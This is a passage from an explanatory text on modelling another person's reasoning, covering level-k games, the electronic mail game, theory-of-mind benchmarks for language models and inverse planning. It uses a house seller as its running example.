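The seller doesn't have the AI's code and couldn't run it in her head, so predicting her doesn't send the AI into an endless loop. The grain-of-truth problem is also easier if she isn't working out a best reply to the AI. For example, if she refuses every first offer out of habit, the AI can include that habit in its list of possible policies without including a copy of itself. But the list still needs something close to her real policy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also applies to endless play, and she may reply only four times.

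The diagonal argument does apply to people who learn what the AI has predicted and react to it. Suppose the seller hates being predictable. The AI can be right about her if it keeps its prediction private. But if it tells her whether she will accept £380,000, she will do the opposite. No yes-or-no prediction that she hears will be correct, even if the AI knows everything about her.

If she reacts less strongly, the AI can allow for her reaction by giving a probability. Suppose that after hearing a forecast of p, she accepts with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. If the AI tells her there is a 90 per cent chance that she will accept, the real chance falls to 36 per cent. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625, or about 56 per cent. If her probability of accepting changes smoothly with the number she hears, at least one correct forecast always exists. If she accepts whenever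 the forecast is below 50 per cent and refuses otherwise, none exists. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by randomising at exactly one half, but a stubborn seller has no reason to randomise. Even when a correct forecast exists, the AI has to know how she reacts to forecasts to find it.

The seller can also react to a prediction that nobody tells her about. If she knows that the buyer has an AI adviser, she may take his £380,000 offer as the lowest price the AI expects her to accept, and hold out for more. She may also have an AI adviser, and then each side has a program trying to model the other. The programs' designers will limit how much they compute, so each program will act on an incomplete model of the other, and the one that reasons less deeply could be deceived in the same way as the receiver in the ultimatum game.

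## How many levels matter for predicting people

An AI that adds one level to its model of the seller can multiply its work by ten. Whether the extra level is worthwhile depends on how deeply people reason, and many experiments suggest that most people stop after one or two levels. But game theorists have proved that a rational player's choice can depend on beliefs so many levels deep that knowing the first ten levels exactly wouldn't be enough to predict it.

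### The guessing game

The best-known evidence for shallow reasoning comes from a game in which each player secretly picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everybody picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and the next steps lead to 15, 10 and 7. After k steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium if fractions are allowed.

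This way of describing players is called the *level-k* model. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as picking at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) collects results from several versions of the game. In Nagel's 1995 experiment, students in groups of 15 to 18 picked 36.7 on average. When she changed the target to half the average, they picked 27.1. Both averages are slightly above the level-1 choices, which are 33.3 and 25. Nobody chose 0, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10.

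A level-2 player would have done well against these students. Two-thirds of their average guess of 36.7 is 24.5, and the level-2 choice of 22 is closer to that than the level-1 choice of 33 or the level-3 choice of 15. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have been far off. To predict this group, an AI needs to know roughly where people stop, and reasoning past that point would make its prediction worse.

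In the level-k model, each player thinks everyone else is exactly one level below them. Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant in 2004, the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which each player thinks the others are spread over all the lower levels. They found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. The table applies both models to the two-thirds game, using a Poisson distribution with that average for the share of players at each level.

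| Steps of reasoning | Share of players | Choice in the level-k model | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy model thinks that 40 per cent of the others pick at random and 60 per cent pick 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and picks two-thirds of that, 26.7. Extra steps soon make little difference, because a player who takes many steps still expects many opponents to take only a few. The model predicts a group average of 33.5. Nagel's students averaged slightly more, and a later group of 18 first-year economics students averaged 29.3.

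### Why one number of levels won't fit everyone

A person can be assigned a low level because they misunderstood the game, rather than because they failed to think about other people. With only two players, the target is two-thirds of the midpoint between their numbers. That is always closer to the lower number, so the lower number wins and 0 can never lose. A player can work this out without predicting what the opponent will do. Yet only 10 per cent of undergraduates chose 0, and only 37 per cent of the audiences at conferences on decision-making in economics and psychology. Many players evidently hadn't understood the game, so levels assigned from their numbers would partly measure how well they understood it.

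The money-request game shows the steps of reasoning more directly. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* explains that a level-1 player asks for 19, expecting the other to ask for 20, and a level-2 player asks for 18.

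People also reason to different depths on different occasions. Alekseenko and colleagues cite studies in which the numbers players chose fell towards 0 over repeated rounds once they could see earlier results, and in which angry players reasoned less deeply. A person's apparent depth in one family of games may not carry over to another, according to another study. Players who score well on tests of cognitive ability also adjust to how able their opponent is, while players below a certain score don't.

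How deeply people reason about each other also depends on the game. *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games* (Goodie, Doshi and Young, 2012) reports four experiments with college-age adults. The games were simpler than those in previous studies and had a fixed total to divide, so one player's gain was the other's loss. People reasoned more deeply by default in these games. They often assumed an opponent was thinking ahead even when that opponent only pursued immediate gain, and they made worse choices as a result.

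A house sale is neither simple nor purely competitive, which suggests shallower reasoning than in those games. But a seller who thinks shallowly about the completion date may think hard about why the buyer offered £380,000, because every pound he saves on the price is a pound she loses. An AI could start by assuming she reasons one or two steps deep and keep some probability on a third. Assuming she always reasons to the same depth would be hard to justify from these experiments.

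### A game in which every layer counts

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which deep reasoning matters a great deal, although the guessing game makes it look unnecessary. The example resembles the exchange between Wellington and Blücher, in which each message added one layer of knowledge, but here the question is what the two commanders should do.

Weinstein and Yildiz give a version with numbers in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). Two players each decide whether to attack. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only the first player sees which. The payoffs are:

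| | The other player attacks | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in good conditions | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Attack in bad conditions | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Nobody should attack in bad conditions. In good conditions, if the other player attacks with probability p, attacking earns 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p), or p − 0.6, so it is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. If good conditions were common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, knew that both knew it, and so on without end, then attacking together and holding back together would both be equilibria.

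The players don't have common knowledge. When conditions are good, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's, which sends back a confirmation. The computers keep confirming each other's messages until one fails to arrive, and each message fails with probability one half. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and chooses an action.

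1. The first player holds back if conditions are bad.
2. Suppose the second player has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, which had a probability of 1/2, or they are good and the first message failed, which had a probability of 1/4. Bad conditions are therefore twice as likely, and the second player holds back.
3. Suppose conditions are good but the first player has received no confirmation. Either the first message failed (1/4) or the confirmation did (1/8). There is a two-thirds chance that the second player received nothing and will hold back. The chance of a joint attack is at most one third, so the first player also holds back.
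4. Suppose the second player has received one message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing since. There is again a two-thirds chance that the last message sent didn't arrive. The first player is then in the position described in step 3 and will hold back, so the second player does too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. After exchanging a hundred, both players know that conditions are good, and each knows that the other knows, yet if they are rational they still hold back.

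More reliable equipment doesn't solve the problem. Even if only 1 per cent of messages fail, a player waiting for the next confirmation thinks there is a 50.25 per cent chance that their own last message was the one that failed. The chance that the other player attacks is therefore below 50 per cent, and it must be above 60 per cent for a player to attack.

Weinstein and Yildiz then replace the bad conditions with excellent ones, in which attacking earns 1.2 with a partner and 0.2 alone. The first player now attacks when there is no message to send. A second player who has received nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that this has happened, and attacks too. At each later step a player thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other attacks, which is just above the 60 per cent needed to make attacking worthwhile, so everybody attacks however many messages they have exchanged.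 This version depends on unreliable messages, because if fewer than a third of them failed, that chance would drop below 60 per cent and the argument would no longer show that everybody attacks.

In either version, a player who has sent and received ten messages in all knows that conditions are good, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through ten layers. An observer who measured those ten layers perfectly would find the same thing in both versions. But the player should hold back in one version and attack in the other, because of a possibility that both players have already ruled out.

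### How general the problem is

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the mail game is one case of a general result about *rationalizable* actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to something the other player might do, where the other player's action has to pass the same test. Both attacking and holding back are rationalizable when good conditions are common knowledge. For any rationalizable action and any number of layers k, Weinstein and Yildiz can construct a second situation in which the player's first k layers of belief are almost unchanged, but that action is the only rationalizable one.

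Game theorists often deal with multiple possible outcomes by adding a rule for choosing among them, such as a stricter definition of equilibrium. The theorem limits how far an observer can trust such rules. In *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that an observer who knows only finitely many layers of the players' beliefs can generally rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalizable choice. The observer could have made those predictions without the rule.

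The theorem assumes that for every action there are conceivable payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this means dropping every assumption about payoffs that the players share, which is too demanding a test in many settings. For example, if the buyer and seller of a house both know that no seller would pay a buyer to take it, a modeller needn't consider chains of belief that end in a seller who would.

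In some games the deep layers also have little effect. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, give a condition under which the effect of all beliefs beyond layer k shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the first few layers are enough for an approximate answer. The guessing game shows this kind of shrinking. If a player expects the others' average to be 30 points higher, the player's choice rises by 20. If the 30-point change is ten layers down, the choice moves by 30 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about half a point.

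In the mail game, the effect of further levels of guessing doesn't shrink, because each player either attacks or doesn't, and one player's switch can be enough to make the other switch. A house sale can involve both gradual and all-or-nothing decisions. The seller might change her counter-offer by a few hundred pounds if her guess about the buyer's guess changed slightly. But she and the buyer might also face all-or-nothing choices that depend on each other. For example, he might pay for a survey only if he expects her to turn away other bidders, and she might turn them away only if she expects him to pay.

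The two players could settle that by talking in the same room. A different way of passing on the news can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator, so that both players are equally well informed and neither is always waiting for the other's confirmation. The players can then coordinate if messages are reliable enough. With the payoffs above, if the mediator sends each player a separate message and the messages fail independently, a player who receives one should attack when the failure rate is below 40 per cent.

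### Whether real players reason this way

Someone who reasons only a few steps wouldn't follow Rubinstein's argument to the end. Suppose a level-0 player attacks as soon as they know that conditions are good. In the version with bad conditions and a failure rate of one half, a level-1 player attacks once they have sent and received at least two messages in all, a level-2 player needs at least three, and each further level needs one more. After ten messages, anyone at level 9 or below would attack. An observer who knew that the players reasoned only a few steps could easily predict this, but the theory of fully rational players predicts that none of them would attack.

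The laboratory evidence is limited. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several versions of the game. Binmore and Samuelson had predicted in 2001 that players would pay attention to messages if they could decide whether to send them, or if communication had a cost. The experiments gave little support for this and in some cases contradicted it. These results count against one theory of when people act on messages, but they don't come close to showing that people hold back because they have reasoned through a dozen layers. Such deep reasoning would be surprising, since few people get past two or three steps in the guessing game.

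So the mail game is a weak reason to give an AI a very deep model of a house seller, because a person would not follow the argument nearly as far as two well-designed programs could. It is a better reason to distrust predictions about two such programs.

### Testing nested beliefs directly

In games, researchers have to infer what a player believed from the player's choice. They can also ask people about beliefs directly, using stories like the one about Sally and Anne, and AI researchers now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, the same kind of question. Researchers usually measure a question's difficulty by the number of layers of belief in it.

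*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting layers of belief can greatly overstate how much reasoning a question requires. Suppose a seller, her husband and her agent all see someone put the spare key in a drawer. The husband leaves, and the other two move the key to a shelf. Then the agent leaves, and the seller moves the key to a jar. Where does the seller think the agent thinks her husband thinks the key is?

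You and colleagues break such a question into its beginnings and find the latest event that settles each one:

- Where the seller thinks the key is: the move to the jar.
- Where she thinks the agent thinks it is: the move to the shelf.
- Where she thinks the agent thinks her husband thinks it is: the drawer, where all three saw it.

The *effective order* of a question is the number of different events on this list, which here is three. If all three people had watched the last move together, that one event would have settled every line, and the effective order would be one even though the question would be worded the same.

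The researchers used this definition to check the hardest questions in three existing tests. Only 36.2 per cent of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6 per cent of those in ExploreToM needed two separate events. Hi-ToM goes up to fourth order, but only 3 of its 120 fourth-order questions (2.5 per cent) needed four separate events, and one or two events were enough for 89. Another shortcut was available in 85 per cent of the fourth-order questions, because the right answer was also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the place where the object really was.

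### What happened without the shortcuts

You and colleagues then built their own test, HOPTOM, deciding who would see each event before they wrote the stories. It has 100 plots, each written once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Each text has five questions, from first to fifth order, whose effective order is as high as their wording suggests. The researchers call these 1,000 questions certified. The test also has 800 control questions, most of which have a lower effective order than their wording suggests.

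GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the test in September 2026. When the models had to answer directly, their average accuracy on the certified questions fell from 73.5 per cent at first order to 20.0 per cent at fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best at fourth order with 32.5 per cent, and the other three scored between 14.5 and 17 per cent.

These results are for models without extended thinking, a setting that lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. With it on, direct answers were right 60.5 per cent of the time at fourth order and 57.9 per cent at fifth. The fall to 20 per cent therefore applies to quick answers and is weak evidence of the most these models could do.

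Telling a model to reason step by step in its answer also helped, but less. On the narratives alone, this raised average accuracy over all five orders from about 40 to 55 per cent, and accuracy at fourth order was 39.3 per cent.

You et al. looked for the source of the mistakes in two smaller models whose internal workings are open to researchers, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Of the wrong answers to fourth-order questions, 75 per cent of Gemma's and half of Qwen's were correct for a shallower question. To see which part of a story an answer depended on, they blocked the model's access to one paragraph at a time. When an answer was right, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event typically made that answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When the model had answered a shallower question, blocking that paragraph made almost no difference, because the model had relied on a different part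 of the story.

The form of the questions also had a large effect on one model. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose from seven options instead of writing its own answer, its accuracy on the narratives' certified questions rose from 35.2 to 89.2 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy barely changed, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. You and colleagues regard the open questions as the better measure, because options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options were other possibilities from the same story, so elimination seems unlikely to explain a gain of 54 points. Claude's low score on the open questions may partly reflect how it answered rather than what it could work out.

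### Leaving the layers to a program

You et al. also devised HOPTRACE, a method that divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and records what happened, who witnessed it, and who knew that those people had witnessed it. The program then answers each question by searching back through these records for the latest event that settles each of the question's beginnings. The table gives average accuracy for the four models on the certified narrative questions, without extended thinking. TimeToM and RecToM are earlier methods that call the model many times per story.

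| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

HOPTRACE beat the best of the other methods by 22 points at fourth order and 38.5 points at fifth, but made no real difference at the first two orders. It also processed far fewer tokens (pieces of text), about 4,200 per story, compared with 86,000 for TimeToM and 165,000 for RecToM. With extended thinking, it reached 83.2 per cent at fourth order and 85.8 per cent at fifth.

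The remaining errors seem to come mainly from misreading the story. On 90 of the questions, the program was right 73.1 per cent of the time with records written by a model, and every time with correct records.

This is consistent with van de Pol and colleagues' proof that such questions are PSPACE-complete in general, because a HOPTRACE record specifies exactly who saw what, so the number of possible worlds doesn't grow. The program needs only one backward search for each layer in the question.

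The AI advising the buyer has no such records of what the seller has seen. HOPTRACE also deals only with definite beliefs, such as the belief that the key is in the jar. It leaves uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs inferred from indirect clues for later work, and these make up most of a negotiation. HOPTRACE does show that following four or five layers can take little computation once somebody has established the facts.

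### How people did on the same questions

Twenty people recruited through a Chinese online survey panel answered questions about three of the stories. They got 33.3 per cent of the certified questions right. At fourth order they got 6.7 per cent right (4 of 60 answers), compared with 41.7 per cent on the fourth-order controls.

The participants couldn't reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the whole text. The participants' low scores may therefore reflect poor memory for the details as much as difficulty with nested beliefs. With only three stories, one awkward question can also shift the results a lot. People did better on third-order questions (58.3 per cent) than on second-order ones (31.7 per cent), which is more likely due to those particular stories than to how people reason. We can't conclude from the pilot whether people or models are better at reasoning about nested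 beliefs.

Street and colleagues claimed in the title of a 2026 paper that *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Their test, MoToMQA, has seven short stories and 70 true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel, with levels from two to six. The levels count the person answering as a layer, so the top level corresponds to three or four layers in the story.

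You and colleagues found that even at the top level, the statements had an average effective order of 2.0, and none of the 70 went above three. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story contained an explicit statement of what the character thought about the others' thoughts. These figures are less certain than those for the other tests because the stories were handwritten and had no log of who saw what, so they used a language model to identify the deciding events.

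Street and colleagues' comparison can still hold for the questions they asked. People and models may do equally well on a test that mostly requires keeping track of two events. But the comparison isn't good evidence that either can keep track of six layers, and an AI predicting a seller would gain little from being able to do so if she reasons only two layers deep.

### How deeply language models expect people to reason

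A language model that can follow five layers may make the opposite mistake and overestimate people's reasoning. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes models that play "too smart" and lose because they expect their opponents to think more logically than they do.

Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models play 16 versions of the guessing game, 50 times each. In the prompt, they described the opponents, for example as undergraduates from various faculties, and told the model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents. In both of Nagel's games, all five models picked lower numbers on average than her students had.

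That alone doesn't show that the models overestimated people, because a player who predicts the average perfectly should pick a number well below it. If a model was trying to win, the average it expected was twice its choice when the target was half the average, and one and a half times its choice when the target was two-thirds of the average. The table lists these expected averages, ignoring the small effect of the model's own number.

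| | Choice, target one half | Average it implies | Choice, target two-thirds | Average it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41 | 22.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25 | 16.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 18 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Students' actual average | | 27 | | 37 |

In the two-thirds game, all five implied averages are below the real one, which fits the university's description. But both versions of GPT-4o came within three points of the winning number, 24.5. In the other game, both GPT-4o versions seem to have underestimated the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly right. Only Llama was far too low in both games.

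The models did worse as stand-ins for people. Alekseenko and colleagues compared each model's average with the human average in six versions of the game and found a statistical match in only 7 per cent of cases. All five models did adjust in sensible directions, picking lower numbers against conference audiences than against first-year students, and lower numbers against people who had scored well on a test of careful thinking. But in the two-player game, none explained that choosing 0 can't lose.

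In other experiments, language models were less sophisticated than people. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that models playing the guessing game reasoned between level 0 and level 1, below the human players in earlier studies. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite a study with a similar result in the money-request game. The models in *Strategizing with AI* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

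Even the wording of the prompt can change the result. When Alekseenko and colleagues replaced the words of their prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average choice in the two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5, from about what a level-2 player would choose to about what a level-1 player would. If an AI adviser is equally sensitive, its estimate of how strategic the seller is could depend on how the buyer phrases his question.

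## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

An AI that knew how many steps ahead the seller thinks would still have to find out what she wants and what she believes. She has little reason to tell the buyer's adviser, so the AI has to work mainly from what she does. Inverse planning does this by asking which goals and beliefs would have produced her behaviour:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

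The left side is the probability of a combination of goal and belief, given what the person has done. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way, which comes from a planning model such as a POMDP. The second is the prior, the probability the AI gave to the combination before it saw any actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a program scales the results to add up to 1, as in a POMDP's belief update.

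### Two explanations for a price cut

Suppose the seller lowers her asking price from £400,000 to £385,000 after two quiet weeks. The AI considers two goals she might have, a quick sale or the highest price, and two beliefs, that another bidder will turn up soon or that nobody will. It first gives each of the four combinations a 25 per cent probability.

| She wants | She expects | Chance that she cuts the price | Probability after the cut |
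|---|---|---|---|
| A quick sale | Another bidder | 40% | 24% |
| A quick sale | Nobody | 80% | 48% |
| The highest price | Another bidder | 5% | 3% |
| The highest price | Nobody | 40% | 24% |

A hopeful seller in a hurry and a patient seller who has lost hope are equally likely to cut the price, so the cut doesn't help the AI tell them apart. A second cut wouldn't help either if both sellers were again equally likely to make it.

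The two kinds of seller may still react differently to news. Suppose another bidder phones, so the seller now expects competition whatever she believed before. A seller who wants a quick sale then has an 80 per cent chance of accepting £380,000, and one who wants the highest price has a 20 per cent chance. The AI assigns a 73 per cent probability to her wanting a quick sale, so it averages over the two kinds and predicts about a 64 per cent chance that she will accept (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2).

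Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people make inferences like these. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. When the dot went round the wall anyway, people rated a goal less likely if the dot could have reached it sooner through the gap. The model makes the same inference, because an agent heading for that goal would probably have taken the shortcut.

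The version of the model in which the dot could change its goal on the way explained these ratings best. It did better than a version with a fixed goal and a simple rule based only on the dot's last move. In all the versions, the dot can see the whole maze, so its beliefs are always correct and only its goal is unknown. Baker and colleagues sketch a model with unknown beliefs but don't test it.

### Why the calculation is hard

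A program can easily check four combinations, but the number grows quickly when a person has several goals. If the seller has 20 concerns, such as the price, the moving date and who will live in the house, and each can take four values, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

In 2013, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard in general. They also studied which restrictions make it easier. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results:

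| What stays small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| The number of actions observed, the options for each action, and the number of goals pursued at once | No |
| The number of actions observed, the options for each action, and the possible values of each goal | No |
| The number of goals pursued at once and the possible values of each goal | Yes |
| The ambiguity of the behaviour and the possible values of each goal | Yes |

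"Tractable" here means that the running time may rise steeply with the quantities that stay small, but no faster than polynomially with the rest of the problem. Ambiguity is the probability that the best explanation is wrong.

If the seller has three concerns with four possible values each, there are only 64 combinations to check. Behaviour is unambiguous when one explanation stands out, as when she drops the price by £30,000 and asks whether the buyer can complete by Friday. Inferring goals and beliefs can still be intractable when there are only a few actions to explain, even if the person had few options each time.

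People usually understand one another quickly. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's "mindshaping" hypothesis suggests that they can because imitation, teaching and social norms make them similar. Zeppi and Blokpoel object that inferring goals is known to be tractable only when each goal has few possible values, and that none of these mechanisms ensures this. Even if everyone shared the same goals, the list of goals could be enormous. House sales, for example, have many conventions, but these restrict the seller's actions more than her reasons for them.

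Kwisthout and van Rooij explain in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* that most ways of approximating the best explanation are also intractable in general. They distinguish three meanings of an "approximate" explanation: one that is nearly as probable as the best, one that resembles the best, or one that is very likely to be the best. An explanation can meet one of these standards but fail another. Suppose the most probable explanation for a price cut is that the seller knows about the damp and wants a quick sale. Another explanation, almost as probable, might be that she doesn't know about the damp and wants the highest price she can get in a falling market. An AI that settled for the second explanation could be badly wrong about how she would react to a survey.

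Sampling is fast when the unobserved facts rarely change the best explanation, provided that each fact has few possible values and is directly connected to only a few others. Kwisthout and van Rooij describe a program that repeatedly fills in the unobserved facts at random, finds the most probable explanation each time, and then picks the one it found most often. If there are two competing explanations and one is more probable in 90 per cent of cases, a majority vote among five samples picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. If it is more probable in only 50.1 per cent of cases, the program needs roughly 680,000 samples to pick it 95 per cent of the time.

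### Thinking of the possible goals

All these methods start from a list of goals that the person might have. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that computer models of goal inference have generally assumed a small, fixed list, so they don't explain how people come up with plausible goals.

If the seller asks whether the buyer will keep the apple tree, most people would suspect at once that she cares about the garden, without first going through thousands of other things she might want. A program could similarly use what she has done to suggest a few goals, then test them with inverse planning.

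This saves a lot of computation, but the suggestions can be misleading. If the seller asks how soon the buyer can complete, the obvious suggestion is that she is in a hurry, but she may be hoping for a delay because her new house isn't ready. Inverse planning will never find that explanation if nothing suggests it.

### Different minds that behave alike

More computing power would let the AI check more explanations, but not choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose the seller is deciding whether to pay for her own survey so that a buyer's survey can't surprise her. She might think there is a 20 per cent chance of a nasty surprise and dread it as much as losing £5,000, or think there is a 50 per cent chance and dread it as much as losing £2,000. Either way, the expected loss is £1,000, so she makes the same decision whatever the surveyor charges.

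A bet could separate the two. A seller who thinks the chance is 50 per cent would pay up to £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if a buyer's survey finds a problem, while the other would pay up to £20. But this works only if £100 is worth the same to her whether or not the survey finds a problem, and buyers don't normally offer sellers such bets.

The problem gets worse if the AI doesn't know how good the person is at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two parts. The *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. They suppose that the AI already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward function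 fits, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the same behaviour. For example:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always does what she wants.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses what she wants least.
- She doesn't want anything, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.

An AI that only has to predict her in those situations can ignore this, because it already knows what she will do. It becomes a problem when the AI acts on her behalf or uses her goals to predict what she will do in new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the AI does for her, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

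### Whether simplicity can settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three odd explanations above need only a line or two more than that, so they are among the simplest available.

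Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help to distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact reverse. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the seller wants more money and is fairly good at getting it. Adding two minus signs to a program that represents this explanation reverses both parts, so that she wants less money and is bad at getting what she wants. The reversed program predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

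Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the odd ones, because it has to specify how large each of a person's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include those details. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, both between cultures and within them, so the details don't simply follow from the behaviour.

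One objection to the conjecture is that an explanation can be complicated and still be the simplest one that works. If the seller's brain really pursues certain goals with certain biases, a program that contains them may be the shortest way to reproduce her behaviour. The odd explanations would then be a line or two longer. Someone could argue similarly against physics that the universe's starting conditions record all later events and its laws just read out that record. Few physicists would see this as a reason to stop looking for simple laws.

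This is a good objection to the conjecture, but we still can't find out what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation. A difference of a line or two can depend on the choice of programming language, and the reversed explanation is still almost as simple as the sensible one. A designer could rule out the three odd explanations by hand, but slightly altered versions of them would remain.

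### What else the AI can use

People constantly infer one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people don't learn them from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would let an AI infer preferences. For example, an AI could assume that sellers generally prefer more money to less, or that people make particular kinds of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on inferring people's preferences together with specific errors, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

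The AI can also use evidence other than the seller's choices. It could have the buyer ask her what she wants, or it could track how long she takes to reply. But it still needs assumptions about how her words and delays relate to her goals. What people say they value can change with the order of the questions, and a seller has a reason not to reveal the lowest price she would accept.

Even a perfect model of a person's brain might not be enough to infer their goals and beliefs. In an online discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether such a model would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a way to convert a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. The model would provide far more evidence than a handful of offers, but somebody would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting something and which counts as making a mistake.

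### When the AI is wrong about people's mistakes

The usual model of imperfect choice, described earlier, treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes can mislead an AI that relies on this model.

Suppose the AI is 95 per cent sure that the seller wants to sell. It assumes that a seller who wants to sell misses 10 per cent of deadlines for replying, and one who has changed her mind misses 50 per cent. The seller then misses four deadlines in a row. Each missed deadline multiplies the odds that she has changed her mind by five, so together they multiply the odds by 625. The AI now gives only a 3 per cent chance that she wants to sell.

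In fact, she wants to sell but rarely checks her email. Suppose the AI had allowed for this from the start by splitting its 95 per cent into 85 per cent for a keen seller who answers promptly and 10 per cent for a keen seller who misses half her deadlines. After four missed deadlines, it would still put the chance that she wanted to sell at 67 per cent. Further missed deadlines would barely change this figure, but the first AI would become more certain of the wrong answer with each one, like the AI that overlooked the boundary dispute.

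Most models of how people infer goals allow only for random mistakes in action, according to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), so they can't represent someone who has adopted the wrong goal or made a bad plan. Sequential inverse plan search accounts for bad plans by assuming that a person plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Like the latent inference budgets described earlier, it allows for limited planning.

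The program keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and part of a plan. After each action, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action well, and replaces the poor ones. Extending plans only when needed takes less computation than working out a complete plan for every goal.

Sequential inverse plan search can also recognise a goal that the person has failed to achieve. Suppose the seller installs a new kitchen to raise the price, and damp from the untreated wall ruins the cupboards. An AI that assumed nearly perfect planning would take the wasted money as evidence that she didn't care much about the price. Sequential inverse plan search can allow for the possibility that she did care but hadn't planned far enough ahead to treat the wall first.

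### Sensible decisions based on a bad memory

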